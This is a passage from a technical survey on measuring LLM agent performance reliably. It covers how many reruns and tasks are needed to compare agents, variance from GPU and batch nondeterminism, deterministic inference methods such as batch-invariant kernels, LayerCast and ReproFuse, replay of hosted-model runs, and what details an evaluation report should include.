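Step 1 estimates how the detector would do on new tasks. The recorded runs already vary by chance, so adding step 2 makes the interval for that estimate slightly too wide. Redrawing only the runs and labels, without step 1, estimates how much the score would vary if someone reran the same benchmark.

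Redrawing labels doesn't remove the bias towards ½, and the extra noise can increase it. If the errors appear independent of the detector's scores, and people have checked a random sample of both labelled failures and labelled successes, the correction formula can be applied on each pass of the loop. Each pass should then redraw the checked sample too, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in α and β. Dividing by 1 − α − β also widens the interval, so the correction is of little use when most labelled failures are false.

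Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest calculating the AUROC separately for each language model judge's labels and averaging the results. In their data, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04 with a single judge, and using four judges halved it. The halving was guaranteed because their calculation draws the judges independently. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges share, and the averaged AUROC is still biased towards ½.

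Comparing two detectors on the same draws and calculating the interval for the difference, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did, cancels much of the variation from easy and hard samples.

All of these intervals treat the trained detector as fixed, so they leave out the variation that comes from the choice of training data. Including that variation requires retraining the detector on each resample, and a task drawn more than once must not appear in both the training and the test data.

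## Calculating how many reruns an evaluation needs

An evaluator who sees one agent score two points above another needs to know whether reruns alone could produce that gap, as they often can. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a system in which four agents help diagnose rare diseases, but only one can change the ranking of candidate diseases. When Chen removed agents that have no effect on the ranking and reran the system, the share of 1,122 patients whose true disease ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 points.

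### The formula for two mean scores

Suppose two agents each run n times on the same benchmark. Let σ be the standard deviation of an agent's score from one run to the next, and δ the true difference between the agents' average scores. An average over n runs has variance σ²/n, so the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n and standard error σ√(2/n).

A standard test calls the difference real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when the agents are equally good. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (a "power" of 80%), the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So δ = (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

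n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

or roughly 16σ²/δ². Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to the lowest, median and highest run-to-run variation among their coding agents. These are the runs per agent:

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs (2 × 7.84 × 2.25 = 35.3, rounded up), and a 2-point gain takes 9. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Raising the power to 95% increases the number of runs for a 2-point gain from 9 to 15.

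### Why one run is never enough on its own

The entries of one run assume that the evaluator already knows σ, as Bjarnason and colleagues state in their appendix. One run of each agent gives two scores but doesn't show how much either would vary, so σ has to come from earlier runs of similar agents.

If the evaluator estimates σ from the same runs, a small run count calculated as if σ were known is too low. With a σ of 1.5 points and two runs per agent, a test detects a 5-point difference 92% of the time if σ is known, but only 45% of the time if σ is estimated from those four scores. A third run per agent raises the 45% to 86%. Larger counts change little, from 9 runs to 10 and from 36 to 37. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives counts for both cases in a paired design, where estimating σ raises them from 12 to 14 and from 45 to 47.

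A pilot gives only a rough estimate of σ. If ten runs give a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 1.0 to 2.7 points, so detecting a 1-point difference could take anywhere from 17 to 118 runs.

Comparing two runs task by task estimates σ much more precisely than comparing total scores. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share d of N tasks on which two runs disagree gives σ = √(d/2N). With 500 tasks and a σ of 1.5 points, this estimate has a relative error of about 4%, compared with about 24% for an estimate from ten total scores. The task-by-task estimate is too low if many tasks tend to fail in the same run.

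### More tasks or more reruns

The 9 runs in the table can show that one agent is better on those 500 tasks. They can't show that it would be better on other tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population, which adds a second source of uncertainty. With N tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

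(B + W/K) / N

Here B is the variance of the success probability p across tasks, and W is the average across tasks of p(1 − p), the variance between reruns of the same task. Adding reruns reduces only the W/K term, while adding tasks reduces both terms.

In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Going from one run to two cuts the variance by a third, going from one to four cuts it by half, and no number of reruns can cut it by more than two thirds.

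Reruns help less on real coding tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The counts from Shen and colleagues for their coding agent imply a narrowing of 13%, almost the same as for the median model.

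In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), "repeat effects" explain only about 1% of the variance in scores, but they cover only shifts that affect a whole run. Random changes in single answers would be part of the 25% to 27% of variance that the study leaves unexplained. Zhou and colleagues found about the same share between reruns of the same problem, so the unexplained variance is probably mostly ordinary rerun noise.

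For a fixed total number of runs, the best design is therefore one run on as many tasks as possible. Reruns become worthwhile when the benchmark has no more tasks, when the question is only about that benchmark, or when new tasks are expensive. If a new task costs c times as much as a run, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs per task is

K = √(cW/B)

With their value of 0.28 for W/B, a second run per task is better than adding tasks only when a task costs more than about 7 times as much as a run. They put the threshold at about 3.5, but at that point the formula gives only one run per task, and the number of runs must be a whole number.

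Switching to temperature 0 does not avoid these problems. In an example by Miller, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Greedy decoding turns each chance into a certain success or a certain failure. W falls to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance of a single run stays the same and reruns can no longer reduce it. Greedy decoding can also change the average score, as it did for DeepSWE-preview. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs if there is enough compute, and FP32 for a single greedy run.

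#### Intervals from pooled runs

A common mistake is to pool all N × K runs and treat them as independent. For Zhou and colleagues' five-run data, this gives an interval about half the correct width for new tasks and about twice the correct width for the fixed benchmark. Averaging each task's runs and then calculating the standard error across tasks gives the right interval for new tasks. For a fixed benchmark, the variance is W/(NK).

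### How pairing saves runs

Two agents tend to find the same tasks hard. If both attempt the same tasks, subtracting their scores task by task cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Miller gives the number of tasks as

N = (1.96 + 0.84)²(ω² + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / δ²

where ω² is the variance, from task to task, of the difference between the two agents' success probabilities. The better the agents agree on which tasks are hard, the smaller ω² is.

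Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, using an ω² of 1/9. But the example's variances of 1/12 and correlation of 0.5 give an ω² of 1/12, so the answer should be 727. Both figures assume no rerun noise. With a W of 1/6 for each model and one run per question, the number of questions needed rises from 727 to about 3,600.

The coding agent that Shen and colleagues studied has a B of about 0.162 and a W of about 0.054. Suppose a second agent has the same values and the two agents' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure). With one run per task, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,500 tasks if both agents attempt the same tasks, or about 3,800 per agent if they attempt different ones.

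Pairing doesn't cancel rerun noise, because that noise is independent for the two agents. Rerun noise therefore makes up a larger share of the variance that remains after pairing, which makes reruns more useful. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the corrected ω², it falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

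It also doesn't reduce the 9 and 36 runs in the first table. On a fixed set of tasks, both agents face the same difficulty, so only rerun noise is left. A claim about new tasks needs much more data. With an invented ω² of 0.05 and the median σ, 9 runs on 500 tasks can detect a 2-point difference on those tasks, but the difference must be 3.4 points to be detectable for tasks of that kind in general. Unlimited reruns would lower that threshold only to 2.8 points.

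Many published rankings don't meet this standard. When Zhou and colleagues used the same problems to compare models with adjacent ranks, they found no significant difference at the 95% confidence level in 12 of the 15 pairs.

### What the intraclass correlation adds

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC) alongside accuracy. It is the share of the variance in single-run results that comes from differences between tasks:

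ICC = B / (B + W)

An ICC of 1 means that every rerun gives the same result. Reruns can reduce the variance of a score by a factor of at most 1/ICC.

They ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. On GAIA, the ICC ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. Unlimited reruns could therefore cut the variance by a factor of 3.3 in the first case but only 1.3 in the second.

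Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their ICC estimates settled at about those counts. These are numbers of runs for measuring the ICC, not for comparing two agents, and they are probably too high even for that. The paper estimates B from the variance of the tasks' average scores, which still contains W/K of rerun noise. With few runs, this makes the ICC too large. Subtracting 1/K from ICC/(1 − ICC) gives a corrected B/W:

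| GAIA level and agent | 2 runs, published | 2 runs, corrected | 64 runs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

After the correction, two runs agree with 64 runs in every case but one. That case had only 26 questions, and the agent solved fewer than 7% of them. Zhou and colleagues, who do make this correction, found that a pilot of two or three runs estimated the ICC with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs would have reduced the error only to 0.08, because most of it came from the choice of problems.

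The ICC depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. This makes it a poor test of an accuracy gain, which Mustahsan and colleagues also say is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too. An agent that solves every task 90% of the time has an ICC of zero. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had a higher accuracy than GPT-4o with search (77% against 64%) but a lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74). GPT-5's reruns varied more, but most of the drop in ICC came from its accuracy differing less between questions. W is more useful than the ICC for planning reruns.

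### Does another GPU type shift the score?

Changing the GPU might only produce another random draw from the same distribution of scores, in which case a rerun on a different GPU is as useful as one on the original. Or it might make the agent slightly better or worse on average, in which case no number of reruns on one machine would remove the error.

The best direct comparison suggests that changing the GPU type acts like another random draw. When *What Does a Harness Repair?* repeated its tests on a second GPU type, only 2 of 54 differences in accuracy had a 95% interval that excluded zero, and chance alone would produce about three. Individual answers were less stable. For another model in the study, about 8% of answers to 799 exam questions changed between right and wrong across two runs on different GPUs, but the study did not test whether the GPUs caused the changes.

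Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, found a similar pattern for other serving changes. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 3,380 questions under greedy decoding on one GPU. Restarting the server changed the grade of 1.38% of answers, and shuffling the questions changed 1.72%. Seven adjustments to the server settings that would make no difference in exact arithmetic each changed between 1.47% and 1.78%, while accuracy stayed within half a point. Storing attention values in 8 bits raised the share to 3.36%, but accuracy barely changed because 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong.

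Software can cause real shifts in scores, such as the gaps between inference programs in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. Scores in that study also differed between H100 and L40 GPUs. But rerunning the same program gave identical results, so the reruns can't show whether the GPU difference is a lasting shift or a single random draw.

Nobody has ruled out that changing the GPU type slightly shifts agents' scores. With a σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point shift would take 36 runs on each GPU type. Even on the same GPU, the evaluation may not match normal use. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* describes one-at-a-time tests and batched services as involving "slightly different models". It found that running prompts alone instead of in batches of 50 changed the next token for 1.0% of them.

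#### Twelve reruns on one GPU type or on three

Let τ be the standard deviation of the shift from one GPU type to another. With G types and m runs on each, the variance of the average score is

τ²/G + σ²/(Gm)

The table gives the resulting standard error in points. It uses a σ of 1.5 points and three invented values of τ, because no one has measured τ for agents.

| Design | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 |
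|---|---|---|---|
| 12 runs on one type | 0.43 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| 4 runs on each of three types | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 1 run on each of three types | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.04 |

If there is no shift, spreading the runs across GPU types does not make the estimate less precise. If the shift is 1 point, three runs on three types are slightly better than twelve on one. The calculation treats the GPU types as a random sample of the types people use, and three types are too few to estimate τ well.

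When two agents are compared on the same GPU types, a shift that affects both equally cancels out, but a shift that affects one more than the other doesn't fully cancel. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same problem for benchmarks with language model judges. If a judge favours one system, adding questions doesn't help, and only adding judges does.

#### Reruns that are too similar

All of these formulas treat reruns as independent, but Rane's results suggest they may not be. Across three restarts with the questions in the same order, the three pairs of runs differed on 25, 53 and 62 answers. Independent runs would normally give counts within about 7 of the average of 47. Perhaps two of the restarts happened to form similar batches.

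This matters when an evaluator judges a serving change by comparing it with reruns. Rane's test rejected an unchanged configuration because its baseline was a single pair of reruns, the pair that differed on only 25 answers. Rane recommends at least three reruns, including some with the requests in a different order.

### Reruns for a single label

One run per task can be enough to estimate an average over 500 tasks precisely, but not to label a single task reliably. A task that the agent solves 90% of the time has a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing three reruns in a row and a 43% chance of passing eight. Requiring eight straight successes to label a task "solved" would therefore reject more than half of such tasks. Even eight straight successes show only that the agent's true success rate on a task is probably above 69% (the lower limit with 95% confidence).

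A majority vote is less strict, but it needs many runs when p is close to one half. The table shows how often it identifies the likelier outcome:

| Chance of success | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65% | 68% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 84% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Suppose each run independently gives a task's more common label, pass or fail, with probability p. When p is 0.7, going from three runs to five makes the majority vote match that label only about 5 percentage points more often. When p is 0.6, the majority vote needs about 65 runs to match it 95% of the time. Estimating p to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes up to 96 runs, with the most needed when p is near 0.5.

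### Protocols for three kinds of evaluation

#### A headline comparison

Suppose the aim is to detect a 2-point difference between two agents on a fixed benchmark of 500 tasks.

1. Run each agent three times as a pilot, on the same tasks and with the task order shuffled. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying in the pilot whatever will vary in real use, which here would include the GPU type.
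2. Estimate σ from the share of tasks on which runs disagree, and put it into the formula. If it is 1.5 points, plan 10 runs per agent on one GPU type, or 12 if they are spread over three types.
3. Give both agents the same number of runs on each type, and fix the total before looking at which agent is ahead.

The count of 10 assumes independent runs, equal σ for both agents, roughly normal scores, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. It also assumes that no GPU type favours one of the agents. Running two agents 12 times each on 500 tasks produces 12,000 trajectories, and the result applies only to those 500 tasks. For a claim about similar tasks, the evaluator should calculate the interval from the per-task differences between the agents, and new tasks are usually a better use of the money than more reruns.

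#### A set of failure labels

Of the labelling rules described earlier, the recorded outcome needs no reruns. For a majority label, a two-stage design saves many runs:

1. Run each task three times and stop if all three outcomes agree.
2. Run the remaining tasks 12 more times and take the majority of all 15.

For a task with a p of 0.7, this finds the more likely outcome 93% of the time and takes 10.6 runs on average. With a p of 0.9, it does so 99.9% of the time and takes 6.2 runs. These figures assume that p stays constant and that the runs are independent, so they hold only for the serving configurations in the test. Saving the counts as well as the labels lets later users see which tasks had close results.

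#### A rare-failure estimate

If an agent fails in none of n independent runs, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n. It takes 299 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. An agent is unlikely to pass such a test unless its true failure rate is far below the limit. For example, an agent that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

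To estimate the failure rate itself, the evaluator needs enough runs to observe several failures. The relative standard error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures. With 16 failures it is about 25%, so the estimate will usually be within two standard errors, or about 50%, of the true rate. If 1% of runs fail, observing 16 failures takes about 1,600 runs.

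Both counts assume that each run uses a different task, drawn at random from the tasks the agent will face. Repeated runs of the same task add less information. With K runs per task, the estimate has 1 + (K − 1) × ICC times the variance it would have with independent runs. At the median ICC of 0.74 that Zhou and colleagues measured, running 320 tasks five times each, for 1,600 runs in total, gives only about as much information as 400 independent runs. Rare failures may have a different ICC, so a pilot on ordinary failures gives only a rough estimate of it.

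If a failure might occur only on one GPU type, runs on the others can't rule it out. To claim that the failure rate is below 1% on each of three types, an evaluator needs 299 clean runs on each, or 897 in total.

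## Tests of deterministic inference and of record and replay

Evaluators can average out numerical nondeterminism with reruns, or they can try to remove it. If they run the model on their own GPUs, they can change the arithmetic so that the same request always gives the same text. Users of a company's service can't do that, so they have to record each run and work from the recording.

### Batch-invariant kernels

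Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations that contain long sums so that the order of additions no longer depends on batch size. In normalisation, one core adds up each row from start to finish, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle. Matrix multiplication uses one kernel configuration for every shape, so it never switches to split-K.

Attention was harder to make batch-invariant, because a single core takes too long to process a long context. A standard kernel splits the context into however many pieces will keep the GPU busy, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, so it always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many other requests are running.

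The new matrix kernels were about 20% slower than NVIDIA's. Generating 1,000 short texts with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. SGLang, another common inference program, adopted the kernels the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for the 42-second version of vLLM.

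Other researchers have measured larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels ran 63% slower than NVIDIA's for one matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B, because NVIDIA's use newer hardware features that the batch-invariant ones don't. In SGLang's deterministic mode, every request in a batch has to use the slower kernels. With 11 requests running, throughput fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second, even if only one of them required a repeatable answer.

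*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time per output token was 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. The largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers, where the queue kept growing. An evaluator who sends requests more slowly should see a smaller slowdown.

Much of this slowdown is avoidable. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, but the software chooses the settings based on the batch. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes these few settings in advance, which reduces the time per token to 1.04 to 1.17 times the ordinary figure. However, the best settings depend on the traffic, and settings tuned for one workload took up to 4.2 times as long on another.

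Another approach is to leave the kernels unchanged and always give them a batch of the same shape, filling empty places with padding. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15% to 324% higher throughput with this approach than with batch-invariant inference. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) measured an overhead of less than 1% over ordinary batching in PyTorch, but its guarantee covers only runs with the same fixed batch size.

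#### How many answers change with load

Xin and colleagues used greedy decoding to run the 1,319 GSM8K problems through SGLang at three levels of load. In the ordinary mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 and its final answer on 16. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points for both models. In the deterministic mode, no text changed.

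Qi and colleagues found that changing the batch shape altered the function call for 2 of 188 queries (about 1%) from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They tested single queries, not full agent runs.

### Current support in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the manual page for its deterministic mode, still described the feature as a beta version in late November 2026. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, on AMD's Instinct GPUs and on Intel's. The page lists the models that the developers have tested, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and many versions of Qwen3. With several GPUs, the guarantee has a gap for models with unusual layer sizes, but none of the tested models has one.

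SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists six supported attention kernels. FlashInfer, one of the most common, can't reuse stored work from earlier prompts in deterministic mode, which makes it a poor choice for agents that repeatedly send the same long history. If the user doesn't choose a kernel, SGLang picks one according to the GPU, so the same command can run different attention code on machines with different GPUs.

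Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both modes on an H200. They compared complete sets of logits bit by bit, first with different batches and then with different ways of processing the same tokens. A model can process a whole text at once, as it does with a prompt (prefill), or one token at a time, as it does when writing (decoding). The table shows how many comparisons matched:

| Deterministic mode and attention kernel | Llama-3.1-8B, different batches | Llama-3.1-8B, prefill against decoding | Gemma-3-4B, different batches | Gemma-3-4B, prefill against decoding |
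|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, Triton | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 242 of 296 | 192 of 384 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, Triton | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 | 256 of 296 | 3 of 384 |

Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so its failures in vLLM's deterministic mode don't contradict the manual. Some of Gemma 3's layers attend only to recent tokens, and FlashAttention 3 uses the longest request in the batch to decide whether it needs to enforce that limit. Another user's long request can therefore change the order of additions in a short one. A difference in logits may not change a token, but an evaluator who turns on the deterministic mode for an untested model should check that it works.

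Xin and colleagues report two more exceptions that matter for evaluations. SGLang's seeded random samples changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule. They also point out that some 8-bit formats scale a model's internal values by a factor calculated over the whole batch. With these formats, both the number and the content of other requests can affect a result.

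Qi and colleagues found variation even with a batch size of one. In four runs of the same prompt on an H100, Qwen3-8B produced two different texts with the default attention kernel from cuDNN, another NVIDIA library. At the 280th decoding step, one logit had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change BF16 can represent at that magnitude. The repeated runs matched once the researchers turned that kernel off. They did not find the mechanism, but a change in batch size can't explain this case.

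### LayerCast and ReproFuse

Batch-invariant kernels don't make outputs match between two types of GPU. Full FP32 nearly does, but according to Yuan and colleagues it takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights of the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications) in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and at most 3.4% of its outputs diverged across their configurations.

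LayerCast makes rounding differences so small that they seldom change a token, although the order of additions can still vary. It saves less time than one might expect because the GPU writes a full FP32 copy of each matrix and then reads it back.

ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, fixes the order itself for the linear layers, in four ways:

1. It converts weights to FP32 inside the cores, a small block at a time, so the GPU reads only half as many bytes.
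2. It avoids tensor cores and uses the multiply-and-add instruction that gives the same bits on every GPU.
3. It chooses the kernel settings from the shape of the matrices alone, without speed tests on the machine.
4. It cuts long sums into a number of segments that depends only on the length of the sum, and adds the segments in a fixed order.

With ReproFuse, the A100, L40S and H100 gave bit-identical results in all seven test multiplications, whereas with LayerCast's method none of the seven results matched on all three GPUs. ReproFuse was 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. For Qwen3-14B, it reduced the memory for weights from 30.4 to 29.0 GiB. These gains are relative to LayerCast, not to ordinary BF16.

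The text still diverged on one problem, the exact tie on the H100 described earlier, because ReproFuse doesn't replace the attention kernel. Because of that kernel, the logits matched bit for bit at only 9.6% of positions in comparisons with the H100, compared with 98.4% between the A100 and L40S. So on the H100, the text still matches mostly because the differences are too small to change a token. The tests cover only single GPUs, and a row's result can change when the batch grows beyond 64.

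One of their tests is relevant to the dispute over thread scheduling. When they combined the segments with atomic adds instead of in a fixed order, 50 repeats gave 50 different results for 15 of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU. The fixed order gave the same result every time and was about 4% faster.

### Checking fast output with LLM-42

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, lets the server generate text with its ordinary fast kernels and checks it afterwards. Suppose it checks four tokens at a time:

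1. Starting from a confirmed token, the server generates three more in whatever batch is running.
2. A second pass processes all four together. This pass always has the same shape, so it always adds in the same order.
3. If the second pass predicts the same three tokens, the server releases them, along with a fourth that the pass has produced.
4. If it disagrees at the second new token, the server keeps the first, takes the second from the checking pass and discards the third. Generation resumes from there.

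The checking pass also overwrites the attention values that the server stored during fast generation, because a small difference left in them could change a later token.

Rollbacks are rare enough to make this practical. When every request needed a repeatable answer, the server had to regenerate tokens equal to 0.3% of those it delivered for chat conversations and 11% for scientific papers. Users can also ask for determinism on individual requests. When one of 11 requests required it, the server produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 in ordinary mode.

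That advantage largely disappears in a benchmark run, where every request must be repeatable. Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and measured a median response time 3.9 to 5.1 times Detent's. LLM-42 makes more sense on a shared server where evaluations are a small part of the traffic.

| Remedy | Same text at any batch size? | Same text on another GPU type? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
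| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes, for tested models | No | From a third more time to several times as much |
| Detent | Yes, with fixed settings | No | 4% to 17% more time per token, plus tuning |
| LayerCast | Nearly always | Nearly always | More time and memory than BF16 |
| ReproFuse | Yes, up to 64 requests | Nearly always | Less than LayerCast |
| LLM-42 | Yes | No | Rises with the share of requests it checks |

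A batch-invariant mode is the simplest choice for an evaluation on one type of GPU. ReproFuse is better if other people have to reproduce the text on different hardware.

### Recording runs of hosted models

With a hosted model, only the provider can choose the kernels. Shah therefore treats the model's response as an input to record, much as a debugger records keystrokes, and makes everything around it repeatable. In practice, this takes four steps:

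1. Save each request exactly, including the system prompt, tool definitions, model version, temperature and seed. Save token numbers as well as text if the service returns them, because the same text can sometimes split into tokens in more than one way.
2. Save the response, with token probabilities if they are available, and every tool result.
3. To debug the agent's program, run it again with the saved responses and tool results in place of live ones.
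4. To study activations, feed the saved tokens through the model in a single pass. This requires access to the model's weights.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter record for audits. Each request fixes the software package, GPU architecture, driver version, decoding settings and seed, and includes a digital fingerprint of any documents or tool outputs. An auditor can regenerate the answer and check that every byte matches. The auditor needs the same GPU architecture, because an honest answer might not match on a different one. A fingerprint can show that someone altered a tool result but can't restore the original, so the evaluator must also keep the full text.

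#### What replay cannot recover

Replay doesn't recover the original activations exactly, because the model generated the text one token at a time and replay processes it all at once. In ordinary vLLM, Qin and colleagues found that only 53 of 384 sets of logits for Llama-3.1-8B matched between generation and replay. In the batch-invariant mode, all 384 matched. Going by Khatri's results, replay is still good enough for most detectors.

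If the provider doesn't release the weights, no one outside the company can read the activations. An evaluator could run the text through an open-weight model, but would then be studying how a different model processes it.

A recording also covers only the path the agent took. If a researcher changes one action, the next tool result isn't in the recording, and the agent needs a live or simulated environment to continue. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason, since rerunning a refund with real tools would send the money twice.

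Finally, a recording contains only one outcome, so replaying a failure repeatedly gives no information about how often the agent fails.

### The objection in "Stochastic CHAOS"

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) extend this last point into a general argument against deterministic inference. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over texts, and that an evaluation using one text per prompt misses the rest of that distribution. Dangerous answers may be rare enough that only repeated sampling finds them. A model may also fail with greedy decoding on a problem it solves in some sampled attempts, so an ability it has can look absent.

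They prefer "distributional reproducibility", where individual answers differ but success rates stay the same across seeds, batches and hardware. They accept that bit-for-bit repeatability is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

Their criticism applies to single greedy answers more than to deterministic kernels. A batch-invariant server can still sample at random. SGLang accepts a different seed for each request, so users can get different answers by changing the seed and reproduce any answer by reusing its seed.

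Suppose an agent fails a task in 10% of runs under random sampling, and an evaluator runs it 100 times with tools that always behave the same way:

| Method | Failures in 100 runs | Can the evaluator repeat a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, greedy | 0 or 100 | Yes |
| Deterministic, sampling with one seed | 0 or 100 | Yes |
| Deterministic, sampling with 100 seeds | About 10 | Yes |
| Ordinary server, sampling | About 10 | Not reliably |
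| Ordinary server, greedy | Depends on the traffic | Not reliably |

The first two rows support the objection. With one seed, there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures, however often the evaluator repeats the run. Evaluators can easily reuse one seed by accident, because SGLang's deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 unless the user sets another. Someone who requests 100 samples without changing the seed could report a failure rate of zero from 100 copies of one output.

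With different seeds, 29 runs are enough for a 95% chance of at least one failure. Numerical noise on an ordinary server can't replace varying the seed, because its effect depends on other people's requests and provides little information about the model's own distribution.

In the third row, the evaluator also has about ten failures to study. Rerunning with the seed reproduces the same failure every time, whereas on an ordinary server it would take ten attempts on average to see another failure, which might have a different cause.

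Repeatability is less useful, however, for testing a fix that changes the prompt. The new prompt changes the logits from the first token, so reusing the old seed amounts to a new random draw. With a 10% failure rate, about nine of the ten failing seeds would succeed even if the fix didn't lower that rate. The evaluator has to compare failure rates over many new runs, and detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430 runs of each version. The old seeds do work for a fix that leaves the model's input unchanged up to the failure, such as a repair to a tool. One run then shows whether the repair prevents that particular failure.

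An evaluator needs many seeds to estimate a failure rate and must be able to repeat a failure to explain it. Deterministic sampling with a recorded seed for each run serves both purposes, if the evaluator can accept slower kernels.

### What an evaluation report should state

Most of these details take one line each to report. Users of a hosted model should give the model version, the run dates and any system identifier the provider returns, and say that the hardware is unknown.

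| Detail to report | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| Exact input tokens, or a fingerprint of them | A prompt that changed between runs, like the Llama template with the current date |
| GPU type and count, for each condition | A difference between machines that looks like a difference between agents |
| Number format of weights, calculations and stored attention values | A supposed FP32 run that used TF32. Cooper and colleagues found that PyTorch's switch for turning TF32 off had no effect on kernels written in Triton. |
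| Versions of the inference program and CUDA, and the attention kernel | Variation from one kernel, like the cuDNN case that Qi and colleagues found |
| Deterministic mode on or off, and a test that it works for this model | False confidence in a mode that doesn't cover the model, as with Gemma 3 |
| Largest batch size, load and order of requests | Answers that change with traffic, or an exact rerun that matches only because the tasks ran in the same order |
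| Temperature and the seed of every run | Repeats of a single sample reported as independent runs |
| Number of runs and successes for each task | An unchanged average that hides changed labels |
| Tool results, time limits and the starting state of the environment | A failure that came from a slow page or a changed website |
| Whether activations come from the original run or from replay, and with which software | A probe that responds to the method of collection |
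| Which run each outcome label describes | Old labels attached to newly generated text |
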